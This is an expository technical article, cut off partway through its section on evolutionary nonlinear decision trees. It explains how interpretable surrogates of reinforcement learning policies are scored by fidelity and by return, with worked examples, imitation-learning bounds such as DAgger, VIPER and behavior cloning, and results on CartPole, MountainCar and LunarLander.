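# When an interpretable surrogate matches a reinforcement learning policy's behavior but not its reward, or the reverse

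## Surrogate policies and the two ways they are scored

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. The decision rule it learns is called a policy. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network with too many weights for anyone to understand by reading them. Researchers therefore often fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the original policy's decisions and study the surrogate instead. One example is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

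Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which is how closely its actions match the original policy's, or by its return, which is the total reward it earns when it runs the task itself. A surrogate can do well on either measure and badly on the other, and it is then unclear what people can learn about the unreadable original by reading the surrogate.

### States, actions and return

MountainCar is a standard practice problem small enough to serve as a complete example. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) describes the version used here. A car in a valley must reach a goal on a hilltop, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

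The state is everything the policy receives at one time step, here two numbers: the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: push left, push right, do nothing. Every step on which the car has not reached the goal brings a reward of −1. One attempt is an episode. It begins with the car at rest near the valley floor and ends at the goal or after 200 steps, whichever comes first, and running out of time counts as failure. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode,

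$$G=\sum_t r_t,$$

so a car that needs about 150 steps earns about −150, and a car that never arrives earns −200. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state s, or, if it is a stochastic policy, a probability to every action.

Training algorithms usually weight later rewards slightly less, multiplying by a discount factor such as 0.99 per step, while evaluations mostly use the plain sum. The value V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the average return from state s onward if π chooses every action. Q<sup>π</sup>(s,a) is the average return from s if the first action is a and π chooses every action after that.

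Dahlin and colleagues trained a network with 1,419 weights on MountainCar using DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learns an estimate of Q and picks the action with the highest value. The network reached the goal in all 100 test episodes, with a mean return of −154.05.

### Fitting a surrogate

In distillation, we run the original policy, record each state it reaches and the action it takes there, and fit a simple model that predicts the action from the state. For MountainCar, Dahlin and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes, balanced the data so that each of the three actions appeared equally often, and fitted trees of two to nine levels to the resulting 167,085 state-action pairs.

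The simple model need not be a tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for MountainCar that fits in three lines. With position x and velocity v, it computes

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

and takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5, with the car rolling left at v = −0.02, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes left. If the car rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and it pushes right. In the middle of the valley, then, it pushes the way the car is already moving, which is how one builds up a swing. Rules are a third format. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, work with tasks where the action is a continuous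 force, and reduce such a version of MountainCar to two rules, each of which covers one region of the state space and gives a linear formula for the force there.

Fitting once, on the states the original visited, is behavior cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi')\big].$$

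Here Π is the class of candidate models (say, all trees of depth five), ℓ is a penalty for departing from the original's action, and d<sub>π</sub> is the original's state distribution, or how often each state occurs when π runs the task. Relying on d<sub>π</sub> causes a problem because, once the surrogate runs the task, its own actions determine which states come next. A tree that pushes the wrong way for a few steps may leave the car stalled halfway up the left slope. A competent original seldom visits that state, so the training data contain few or no examples of what to do there. One error then leads to others, a problem known as compounding error.

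Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to fix this problem. Its first round is behavior cloning. In the second round, the surrogate performs the task, and the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state the surrogate reached, including those reached by mistake. The researcher adds these new pairs to the old ones, fits a new surrogate to all of them, and repeats the process, finally keeping the version that did best in validation. In early rounds the original may take some of the actions, because the first surrogates tend to reach states that no later one will visit. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a variant that adds only states where the two policies' actions differ markedly.

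Kohler and colleagues combine the main procedures into one algorithm with two settings, the number of rounds and whether states are weighted. One round gives behavior cloning, and several rounds give DAgger. Weighting each state by how much the choice of action matters there turns DAgger into Q-DAgger, whose weights are also used for scoring, as described below. In their experiments on classic control problems and simulated robots, behavior cloning produced surrogates with lower returns than DAgger did.

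### Measuring fidelity

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines fidelity as a distance between the original policy and the interpretable one, and much depends on which distance is used. For discrete actions, the usual measure is agreement, the number of states in a set D for which both policies select the same action.

$$F=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf 1\big[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\big]$$

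The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses this formula for surrogates of agents that play Atari games and land a simulated spacecraft. The test is open-loop because the surrogate chooses actions for recorded states, and its choices don't affect which states come next.

A surrogate can have high agreement with the original policy while ignoring the state, if the original usually takes the same action. Suppose a log holds 10,000 states, and the original pushes right in 9,000 of them. A surrogate that always pushes right scores 90%, but it is wrong in all 1,000 states where the original does something else, and those may be the only states with anything to explain. Qian and colleagues set aside results from two agents as uninformative for this reason. One, playing Ms. Pac-Man, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and the other,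 playing Road Runner, did so in all 278,159. The fitted trees consisted of a single leaf, and every surrogate matched perfectly.

Class-balanced agreement computes the match rate separately for each action of the original and then averages the rates:

$$F_{\text{bal}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{s\in D_a}\mathbf 1\big[\hat\pi(s)=a\big],$$

where A contains the actions that the original takes somewhere in D, and D<sub>a</sub> contains the states where it takes action a. If the original uses all three actions, the always-right policy now scores 33%. (Balancing the training data, as Dahlin and colleagues did, is a different operation: it changes the tree, and leaves the score as it was.) Another correction compares the surrogate with the constant policy outright. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, does this for surrogates of classifiers, with a skill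 score equal to 1 minus the surrogate's error divided by the error of a reference predictor. Carried over to the example, a tree with 95% agreement makes half as many errors as the constant policy and has a skill of 0.5. The constant policy has a skill of 0.

Policies can often agree by chance. If two unrelated policies each push right at random 90% of the time and left otherwise, they agree in 82% of states (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) reports that separately trained policies for a two-action task agreed on 51.4% of fresh states, about what coin tosses would give, although the rule sets extracted from them overlapped substantially.

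When actions are continuous, exact matches hardly ever occur, and the standard measure is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\lVert\hat\pi(s)-\pi(s)\rVert^2 .$$

Mean squared error depends on the units of the action, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rescale it by the output range to compare tasks. It also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across states. A surrogate that is off by 0.1 in every state has an error of 0.01, and so does one that is perfect in 99 states out of 100 and off by 1.0 in the last. Some researchers instead report R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the original's actions, so always guessing the average action scores 0, much as in Burger's skill score. *DreamTest* (2026), which trains a model to simulate an agent's episodes and search them for failures, reports R² values of 0.82 for a parking task, 0.79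 for a simulated humanoid and 0.64 for a car that steers from camera images.

Stochastic policies call for a comparison of probabilities. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states in D:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The KL divergence from the original policy's action distribution to the surrogate's is 0 when the two coincide and grows as they separate. It can rank surrogates differently from agreement. If the original gives two actions 51% and 49% and the surrogate gives them 49% and 51%, their preferred actions differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the original gives one of the two actions 99% and the surrogate gives the same action 51%, their preferred actions match, but the divergence is 0.62. Decision trees pose a practical problem because a leaf that holds a single action gives all others probability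 zero, which makes the divergence infinite wherever the original gives any of them a nonzero probability.

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) used this divergence to train small networks to imitate large ones. The large networks produced Q-values, which the researchers converted into probabilities using a "temperature" that sets how strongly the probabilities favor the best action. At their temperature of 0.01, an action with a Q-value of 10.00 is about 148 times as probable as one with a Q-value of 9.95. At a temperature of 1, the two would be almost equally probable. A divergence computed from Q-values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

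All these measures treat a disagreement in one state like an equal disagreement in any other. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, charge each disagreement what it costs:

$$\ell(s,\hat\pi)=V^{\pi}(s)-Q^{\pi}\big(s,\hat\pi(s)\big)$$

This is the return lost if the surrogate chooses one action in s and the original chooses every action after that. If the car needs 60 more steps to reach the goal and a wrong push raises that to 62, the loss is 2. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and earns one point for each step the pole stays up, a wrong push just before the pole tips over can lose all the remaining points. Such a state is called critical. The loss can also be negative, since the original is seldom perfect and the surrogate's action may be better. The gap in return between the two policies equals this loss averaged over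 the states the surrogate itself visits, multiplied by the number of steps.

For training, Bastani and colleagues give each state a weight w(s), the most that a wrong action could cost there, and the same weights turn agreement into a value-weighted score:

$$F_w=\frac{\sum_{s\in D} w(s)\,\mathbf 1[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)]}{\sum_{s\in D} w(s)},\qquad w(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If 99 ordinary states each have weight 1 and one critical state has weight 99, a surrogate that errs only in the critical state has 99% plain agreement but 50% weighted agreement. Weighting requires the original policy's Q-values, which many training algorithms never compute. In those cases, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the original policy's action probabilities instead.

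Agreement over whole episodes is the most demanding standard. If disagreements were independent, a surrogate with 99% agreement per step would match the original through an entire 200-step episode only 13% of the time. DreamTest separately checks whether the actions match, whether the sequence of states stays close, and whether the episode ends at about the right time. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) compares sequences of states by starting two policies from the same state, taking the largest distance between their states at any time step, and averaging this over many pairs of runs. Sequences of actions can be compared by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. *The Replay Gap* (2026) uses an edit distance scaled by length for language-model agents whose underlying model changes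 partway through a run. The runs with a change had average distances of 0.575 to 0.951, but control runs without one had distances of 0.093 to 0.717. When chance affects the runs, the original policy also varies from one run to the next, so a surrogate's distance from the original should be compared with the distance between the original's own runs.

### Which states to compare on

Each of these formulas is computed over a set of states, and a score is incomplete unless that set is reported. Three choices are common: the states the original policy visits, the states the surrogate visits when it runs the task, and a uniform grid over all possible states. Anyone with access to the original policy can use any of the three, because its action can be computed for any state.

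Agreement between the same two policies can vary widely depending on which states are used to measure it. For example, a surrogate might disagree with the original MountainCar policy everywhere inside one region of the state space and nowhere outside it. If the region covers 30% of a uniform grid but the original spends only 1% of its time there, agreement is 70% on the grid and 99% on the original's states. If the surrogate gets stuck in the region for half of its running time, agreement on its own states is 50%.

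Dahlin and colleagues measured agreement on a grid of 100 by 100 points for MountainCar. A grid is not feasible for a racing game whose states are images of 96 by 96 pixels, so there they tested on held-out recordings of the original policy. They also suspect that their grid for CartPole covered many states that a good controller rarely meets, which may be why agreement on the grid did not track return closely. Burger shows the same effect for classifiers. The squared disagreement between surrogate and classifier averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighborhood of the input being explained, but 0.1094 close to that input. The larger disagreement near the input had little effect on the overall average because few test points fell there. Any test set should contain only states that the surrogate was not fitted on, because a large enough tree can memorize its training states.

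### Measuring return

Measuring return requires a closed-loop test, in which the surrogate runs the task and handles the states its own actions lead to. The basic figure is the mean return over many episodes, with some indication of spread. Uncertainty in the mean is easy to confuse with variation between episodes. Dahlin and colleagues report −154.05 ± 0.79 for their MountainCar network, where 0.79 is the 95% margin of error of the mean over 100 episodes. By the usual formula, this implies a standard deviation of about 4 between single episodes. Training also adds variation, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues train three original policies per task and three surrogates for each, then average over the nine surrogates.

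The starting states also affect the score. Many Atari games are nearly deterministic, so a player could memorize a sequence of moves from a fixed opening. Rusu and colleagues guarded against this by starting their test episodes from positions that human experts had reached.

A mean return can hide failures, so for tasks with a definite goal it should be reported with the completion rate, the share of episodes that reach the goal. Suppose a MountainCar surrogate reaches the goal in 110 steps in half of its episodes and runs out the 200-step limit in the rest. Its mean return is −155, almost the same as that of the network, which reaches the goal in every episode.

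To compare tasks with different scales, many researchers divide the surrogate's return by the original's. This works reasonably well when all scores are well above zero. For example, Rusu and colleagues report that their distilled network for Q\*bert earned 155.0% of the original's score. But when returns are negative, a better surrogate gets a lower percentage. In the table, Dahlin and colleagues measured the network's return, and the quicker surrogate is invented.

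| MountainCar policy | Mean return | Percentage of the original's return | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quicker surrogate | −120 | 78% | 1.74 |
| The original network | −154.05 | 100% | 1.00 |
| A surrogate that always fails | −200 | 130% | 0.00 |

The surrogate that never climbs the hill gets the highest percentage.

Original returns near zero cause a different problem, because dividing by a small number inflates the percentage. On LunarLander, the spacecraft task, Qian and colleagues report surrogates of one agent that earned 198.4% and −1471.0% of its return. The second figure could mean that the original earned 10 points and the surrogate lost 147, or that the original earned 200 and the surrogate lost 2,942. If the original's return were −10, the same figure would mean that the surrogate earned 147. Readers need the raw returns to interpret such percentages.

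Normalized return, in the last column of the table, avoids the upside-down ranking by measuring from the return of a policy that acts at random:

$$G_{\text{norm}}=\frac{G_{\hat\pi}-G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\pi}-G_{\text{random}}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the original policy scores 1. The table uses a random return of −200, on the assumption that random pushing almost never gets the car to the top in 200 steps. Kohler and colleagues rescale their results this way before pooling them across tasks, then average only the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme failures don't dominate. The score is still unreliable when the original policy is barely better than random, because the denominator is again close to zero.

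### Four combinations and five purposes

Given a threshold for what counts as high, a surrogate's fidelity and return scores can combine in four ways. Both are high if the tree pushes the car the same way as the network nearly everywhere and arrives in about the same time. Both can also be low. Fidelity is high and return low if the tree matches the network in 98% of the network's recorded states but pushes the wrong way at the turning point on the left slope, so the car never gets out of the valley. Fidelity can also be low and return high, because the car can get up the hill in more than one way. A surrogate that rocks the car back and forth once more than the network does, in shorter swings, could arrive just as soon while disagreeing with the network in a large share of states.

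How much this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Dahlin and colleagues want it to replace the network on devices with too little computing power to run the network. Others keep the network running and want to predict what it will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) turn the path through a distilled tree into a written explanation and test whether people who read it can predict the agent's next action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues look for faults in the original policy by mirroring a surrogate's rules and checking whether the original does better when the mirrored rule overrides it. Bastani and colleagues want to prove properties of a policy, for example that a controller never loses a simplified game of Pong, which is far easier with trees than with networks. An engineer or auditor may want to know what the network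 itself computes between receiving a state and producing an action.

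## A constructed problem in which the closer imitator earns less

An agent walks through 100 rooms in a row, each with a left door and a right door. Both doors lead onward in every room except room 50, where the right door leads onward but the left door leads out of the building and ends the walk. The only reward is 1, for getting through room 100. The original policy always takes the right door, so its return is 1.

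Surrogate A takes the right door everywhere except in room 50. It agrees with the original on 99% of the original's states but earns a return of 0. Surrogate B takes the left door everywhere except in room 50. It agrees with the original on only 1% of those states but earns a return of 1.

Testing A only on the states it visits barely changes its agreement with the original. A reaches only rooms 1 to 50 and matches the original in 49 of them, which is 98%. It helps to weight each disagreement by the reward it loses. A wrong door loses nothing in 99 rooms and the whole reward in room 50, so value-weighted agreement is 0% for A and 100% for B. But this score doesn't reflect B's mismatches with the original in the other 99 rooms, so A is still the better choice for predicting which door the original will choose next.

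### Two surrogates that cannot copy the original

In the rooms, a learner free to choose any policy would copy the original. Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem in which the learner has only two candidate policies, neither of which can copy the original, and the one that disagrees with the original less often earns less reward. A learner that chooses by counting disagreements therefore picks the worse policy.

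The problem is a line of cells numbered from −k to k. The agent starts at cell 0 and can move left, right or down, for at most T = 3(k+1) steps. A reward of T lies below cell −(k−1), one cell short of the left end. Cell k, at the right end, gives a reward of T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The episode ends early if the agent collects either reward, steps off the left end, or tries an action that is unavailable in its current cell. The original policy, which is optimal, walks left to cell −(k−1) and goes down. The two candidates are "always left" and "always right".

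Let k be 9 and α be 0.5, so that T is 30. The original policy takes eight steps left, goes down and earns 30. Always-left passes through the same cells, but at cell −8 it continues left to cell −9 and earns nothing. Always-right takes nine steps right and earns 29.5.

| Policy | Return | Matches in the original's nine decisions | Disagreements in its own run, per step of the horizon | Mean loss per step |
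|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 8 | 1/30 | 1 |
| Always right | 29.5 | 0 | 9/30 | 0.017 |

The last column uses the loss from the previous section, V<sup>π</sup>(s) − Q<sup>π</sup>(s, π̂(s)). Always-left makes a single mistake, with a loss of 30. Always-right disagrees nine times, but the first eight disagreements have zero loss because even from cell 8, the original could turn around, walk 16 steps left and still reach the treasure within the 30 steps. Only the ninth step, into cell 9, has a loss, which is 0.5.

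Longer lines widen the contrast. As k grows, always-left's rate of disagreement, 1/T, shrinks toward zero, while always-right's, k/T, approaches one third. Their losses go the other way: always-left's stays at 1 and always-right's, α/T, vanishes. This is the theorem that Bastani and colleagues prove. (Their proof gives always-right a disagreement rate of 1 − 1/T, which overlooks the steps left over after the episode ends. The theorem needs only a rate that does not shrink, so it stands.)

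### Where a difference in return comes from

In both problems, the costs of the surrogate's separate actions add up exactly to the difference in return. This holds for any two policies in any task:

$$G_{\hat\pi}-G_{\pi}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\big[A^{\pi}(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))\big],\qquad A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage A<sup>π</sup>(s,a) is how much better or worse action a is than the original's usual choice in s if the original acts from then on. It is the loss from the table with its sign reversed. V and Q here count the rewards over the remaining steps, so they depend on the time as well as the state.

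The identity follows from comparing mixed policies in which the surrogate chooses the first t actions of an episode and the original chooses the rest. With t = 0 the mixed policy is the original, and with t = T it is the surrogate. The policies that switch after t − 1 steps and after t steps reach the same states equally often at step t, because the surrogate controls both until then. At step t, the first policy takes the original's action and the second takes the surrogate's. The original controls both afterward. Their returns therefore differ by the advantage of the surrogate's action at step t, averaged over the states the surrogate reaches at that step. Adding these differences from t = 1 to t = T gives the formula. Ross and colleagues prove their bounds this way. Kakade and Langford (2002) had earlier proved the version for discounted rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement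 Learning*, and researchers now call the identity the performance difference lemma.

The sum runs over the states the surrogate visits and weights each action by how much reward it loses, while agreement on recordings of the original does neither. The lemma holds for any pair of policies, so one can swap the two and average over the original's states, but the advantages must then be the surrogate's. These measure what each action would be worth if the surrogate acted from then on, which recordings of the original do not show.

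### What equal return leaves open

If the two returns are equal, the advantages along the surrogate's path add up to zero on average. When the original is optimal, no action can have a positive advantage, so all the advantages along that path must be zero. The surrogate may then often act differently from the original, but none of the differences in the states it visits reduces its return. Surrogate B in the rooms is one example. Always-right is another when α is 0, since it earns exactly as much as the original while matching none of the original's nine decisions.

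Trained policies are rarely optimal, so a surrogate can gain reward where it disagrees with the original, and these gains can cancel its losses elsewhere. Suppose that room 20 has a coin behind the left door and room 70 has one behind the right door, each worth 1, and that both doors still lead onward. The original always goes right, so it misses the first coin and takes the second. A surrogate that goes left in rooms 20 and 70, and right everywhere else, takes the first and misses the second. The returns are equal and agreement is 98%, but each disagreement changes the return by 1. Comparing only the total returns would miss both the surrogate's mistake in room 70 and the original's mistake in room 20, which the surrogate happens to correct.

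The same ambiguity affects returns that are close but not equal. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree of 9,757 nodes to a network that makes a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run. The tree earned 4,014 and the network earned 4,189. By the identity, the advantages along the tree's path sum to about −175 per episode. That total could come from thousands of tiny losses, from a few larger ones, or from losses totaling much more than 175 that improvements elsewhere mostly offset.

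### What high agreement guarantees

Agreement does guarantee a good return if it is high enough. Suppose the original is deterministic, and start both policies in the same state with the same chance events in the environment. They pass through the same states until the first one in which their actions differ. Let e be the average rate per step, on the original's states, at which the surrogate would act differently. An episode of T steps then contains eT disagreements on average, so at most a share eT of episodes can contain any at all. In every other episode the surrogate does exactly what the original does. If each step pays between 0 and 1, an episode that diverges can lose at most T, and so

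$$G_{\pi}-G_{\hat\pi}\;\le\; eT\cdot T \;=\; eT^2 .$$

The result goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

With episodes of 1,000 steps, 99% agreement puts no useful limit on the loss of return. At that rate e is 0.01 and eT is 10, so every episode may diverge, and the formula gives a maximum loss of 10,000 when the most that can be lost is 1,000. At 99.999% agreement, or e = 0.00001, at most 1% of episodes diverge and the return falls by at most 10.

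The bound is pessimistic for many tasks, but some come close to it. Suppose there are 1,000 rooms, each right door earns a point, and any wrong door ends the walk. A surrogate that errs at random in 1% of rooms earns about 99 points on average, and one that errs in 0.001% earns about 995. Errors can do similar damage without ending the episode. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. After one error, all later items are wrong until a second error makes them right again. With a 1% error rate, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 475 wrong items in 1,000.

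Confirming 99.999% agreement state by state requires testing a huge number of states, and states from the same episode are not independent. It is easier to count the episodes that contain any disagreement. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss is at most Rρ, where R is the largest possible return and ρ is the share of the original's episodes in which the surrogate would disagree at least once. If 300 independent episodes contain no disagreement, ρ is below 1% with 95% confidence. The episode count is also more informative when disagreements cluster. An average of ten disagreements per 1,000-step episode could mean ten in every episode or 500 in every fiftieth. In the second case ρ is 2%, so the surrogate loses at most 2% of R, or 20 points if R is 1,000.

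### Weighting states by the cost of the worst action

DAgger collects training states from the surrogate's own runs, which leads to a different guarantee. Let ε be the rate of disagreement on the states the surrogate visits, and u the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. Each term in the identity is then a loss of at most u times the chance of a disagreement, so the total loss is at most uTε. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small if the original can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If no mistake loses more than 2 points, a surrogate with 1% disagreement over 1,000 steps loses at most 20. However, a single critical state can make u as large as order T, which makes the bound quadratic again, even if the surrogate never errs in that state.

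VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), by Bastani and colleagues, proceeds in rounds like DAgger, but before fitting each tree it draws a new training set from all the pairs collected so far. It chooses each pair with probability proportional to the weight w(s) from the previous section, which is the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. It then fits the tree with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm. CART needs no changes because the resampled data already reflects the weights. A state with weight 99 appears about 99 times as often as a state with weight 1.

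The matching bound on the loss is Tε<sub>w</sub> plus a term that grows at most logarithmically, where ε<sub>w</sub> is a training error that weights each disagreement by w(s). DAgger's bound, uTε plus a similar term, gives a disagreement in any state the weight u. Suppose that over 1,000 steps a wrong action loses at most 1 point in ordinary states and 1,000 in critical ones, and that a surrogate disagrees in 1% of states, none of them critical. The leading term of DAgger's bound is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The leading term of the weighted bound is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

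This guarantee applies to Q-DAgger, the version for models with a convex training loss. Decision trees lack such a loss, so VIPER's weighting is a heuristic, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. It still worked well in their experiments. On Atari Pong, with ball and paddle positions as the state, they compared the smallest trees that reached a given score. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, compared with 7,967 for DAgger, and 127 nodes for a score of 20, compared with 3,459. They attribute VIPER's smaller trees to its accuracy on critical states.

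The weight uses the worst action as a stand-in for the action the surrogate actually takes. With two actions, as in the rooms, only one can be wrong, so both give the same loss. With more actions, the two losses can differ widely, as they do in the treasure problem. Every cell from −8 to 8 has some action that ends the episode with nothing, because unavailable actions do so, and every cell therefore has weight 30. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so VIPER, given only the two candidates, would choose always-left in every round. The theorem about that problem concerns the exact loss, which is zero for the first eight steps of always-right.

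When several agents act together, it is even harder to determine how much reward an action would lose. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend VIPER to teams by averaging the loss from an agent's worst action over what the other agents might do. They also discard training examples in which too few of the agents' trees predict the right action, reasoning that one correct move helps little if the teammates move wrongly.

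### When episode length stops mattering

The bound eT² takes the error rate as given and assumes the worst about how the errors are spread. Foster and colleagues asked whether longer episodes really make imitation harder, and found that under certain conditions they do not, even for behavior cloning, which never lets the surrogate act during training. For a deterministic original and n recorded episodes, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

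$$G_{\pi}-G_{\hat\pi}\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate surrogates. T does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4% of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 100,000.

The fit must use the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The original policy must be among the candidates, and the set of candidates must not grow with T, as it would if the surrogate had a separate rule for every time step. R must not grow with T either, or the bound grows in proportion to R. If every step can give a reward of 1, then R = T and the bound is linear in T, which is still better than quadratic.

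The proof uses ρ, the share of episodes that contain any disagreement. The logarithmic loss, summed over the steps of an episode, measures how probable the whole episode is under a candidate, so fitting treats each episode as one observation, however long it is. This share then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It is also the same whichever policy is in control, because the two policies visit identical states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from the original's states to the surrogate's without the factor of T that this step adds in the older argument.

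Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, with rewards rescaled to keep R constant. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walker or the Atari game Beamrider, but they did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences required a more complex original network, and therefore a larger set of candidates.

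Noise in the recordings can bring back the dependence on length. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an original that sometimes takes a random action, and a learner meant to match its noise-free version. From recordings alone, the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with T. One reason is that, with 1% noise, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 is free of random actions. If the learner can query the noisy original at states from the learner's own runs, as in DAgger, the number of episodes required grows only polynomially.

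For interpretable surrogates, the condition most likely to fail is that the candidates include the original policy. People choose a tree of depth five because it is much simpler than a network, and such a tree usually cannot reproduce the network exactly. Foster and colleagues show that if the best candidate still disagrees with the original at a rate of ε per step, behavior cloning that counts disagreements guarantees only that the loss is at most of order RTε, plus the error from limited data, and that no better guarantee of this kind is possible. When the reward at every step can be as high as 1, this is the quadratic bound again. They can remove the factor of T if some candidate is close to the original in chi-squared divergence between distributions over whole episodes, which is a stricter measure. But for a tree with one action per leaf, both this divergence and the Kullback–Leibler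 divergence are infinite if the tree disagrees with the original in any state the original visits.

A better training procedure can repair only part of this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting that includes distilling a strong model into a weaker one. It constructs cases in which a good candidate exists, but fitting by logarithmic loss selects one whose squared distance from the original is larger by a factor of order T. It also proves that no training objective that adds up losses step by step, including those used by DAgger and its relatives, can avoid such a factor in general. The recordings contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method for extracting that information requires an impractical amount of computation.

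A surrogate can also fall short because it receives less information than the original. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained policies for simulated walkers on the exact state of the body, then distilled them into policies that saw only the last few camera images. As the researchers added noise to the motors, distillation did worse relative to training directly on the images. Adding noise while training the original sometimes improved both the distilled policy's return and its accuracy in predicting the original's actions.

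More data cannot remove the errors of a surrogate that is too simple or receives too little information. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that such a learner must interact with the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes lose the most reward. They describe a humanoid controller that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there. If its agreement with the original policy were measured on recordings of that policy, its actions in the second half of the flip would count toward the score, even though it never reaches those states when it runs the task itself.

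## Rule trees for CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander

On standard control tasks, too, a surrogate's agreement with the original policy does not reliably predict its success. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues showed this in an early controlled experiment, *Interpretable-AI Policies using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees for Discrete Action Systems* (2020). For each task, they kept the original policy and the fitting method fixed and changed the training data. The journal version, *Toward Interpretable-AI Policies Using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees for Discrete-Action Systems*, followed in 2024. Dhebar's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Using Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), reports further results.

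### The tasks and the trees

The four tasks are CartPole, MountainCar, CarFollowing and LunarLander. In CartPole, the policy observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and pushes the cart left or right for at most 200 steps. In CarFollowing, the policy drives a car behind another that accelerates at random. At each step it accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s², and the reward is highest when the gap is close to 30 meters. In LunarLander, the policy must land a spacecraft safely. The state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the rate of rotation, and one for each leg that shows whether it touches the ground. The policy can fire the left, main or right engine, or none. The original policy is a neural network in every task except MountainCar, where it is a table with 151,941 entries.

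An ordinary decision tree compares one variable with a threshold at each step, so it needs many steps to approximate a slanted or curved boundary between actions. The nonlinear decision tree can combine several variables in one test,

$$w_1B_1+w_2B_2+w_3B_3+\theta\le 0,$$

where each B is a product of state variables raised to whole-number powers between −3 and 3. Some tests take the absolute value of the sum and compare it with a constant. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates in a population, searches for the powers and favors tests with few variables. For each choice of powers, another such algorithm finds the weights that best separate the actions.

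One of the CartPole trees has a single test. It pushes left if

$$\left|\,0.67-0.18\,\frac{x}{\varphi^2}-\frac{0.63}{\omega^2}\right|\le 0.24$$

and right otherwise. Here x is the cart's position, φ the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity, each rescaled to run from 1 to 2 over the training data so that the test never divides by zero. With the cart at the center and the pole momentarily still, a lean of 0.02 radians to the left makes the expression 0.20, and the tree pushes left. The same lean to the right makes it 0.26, and the tree pushes right. This one test matches the network in 91.45% of test states and completes every episode.

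### High completion despite imperfect agreement

For the main comparison, the researchers fitted each tree to 10,000 states recorded from the original network's episodes. The CartPole trees agreed with the network in about 92% of test states and completed 100% of episodes. The network pushes left and right almost equally often, so a policy that always pushed the same way would have agreed with it in about 50% of states.

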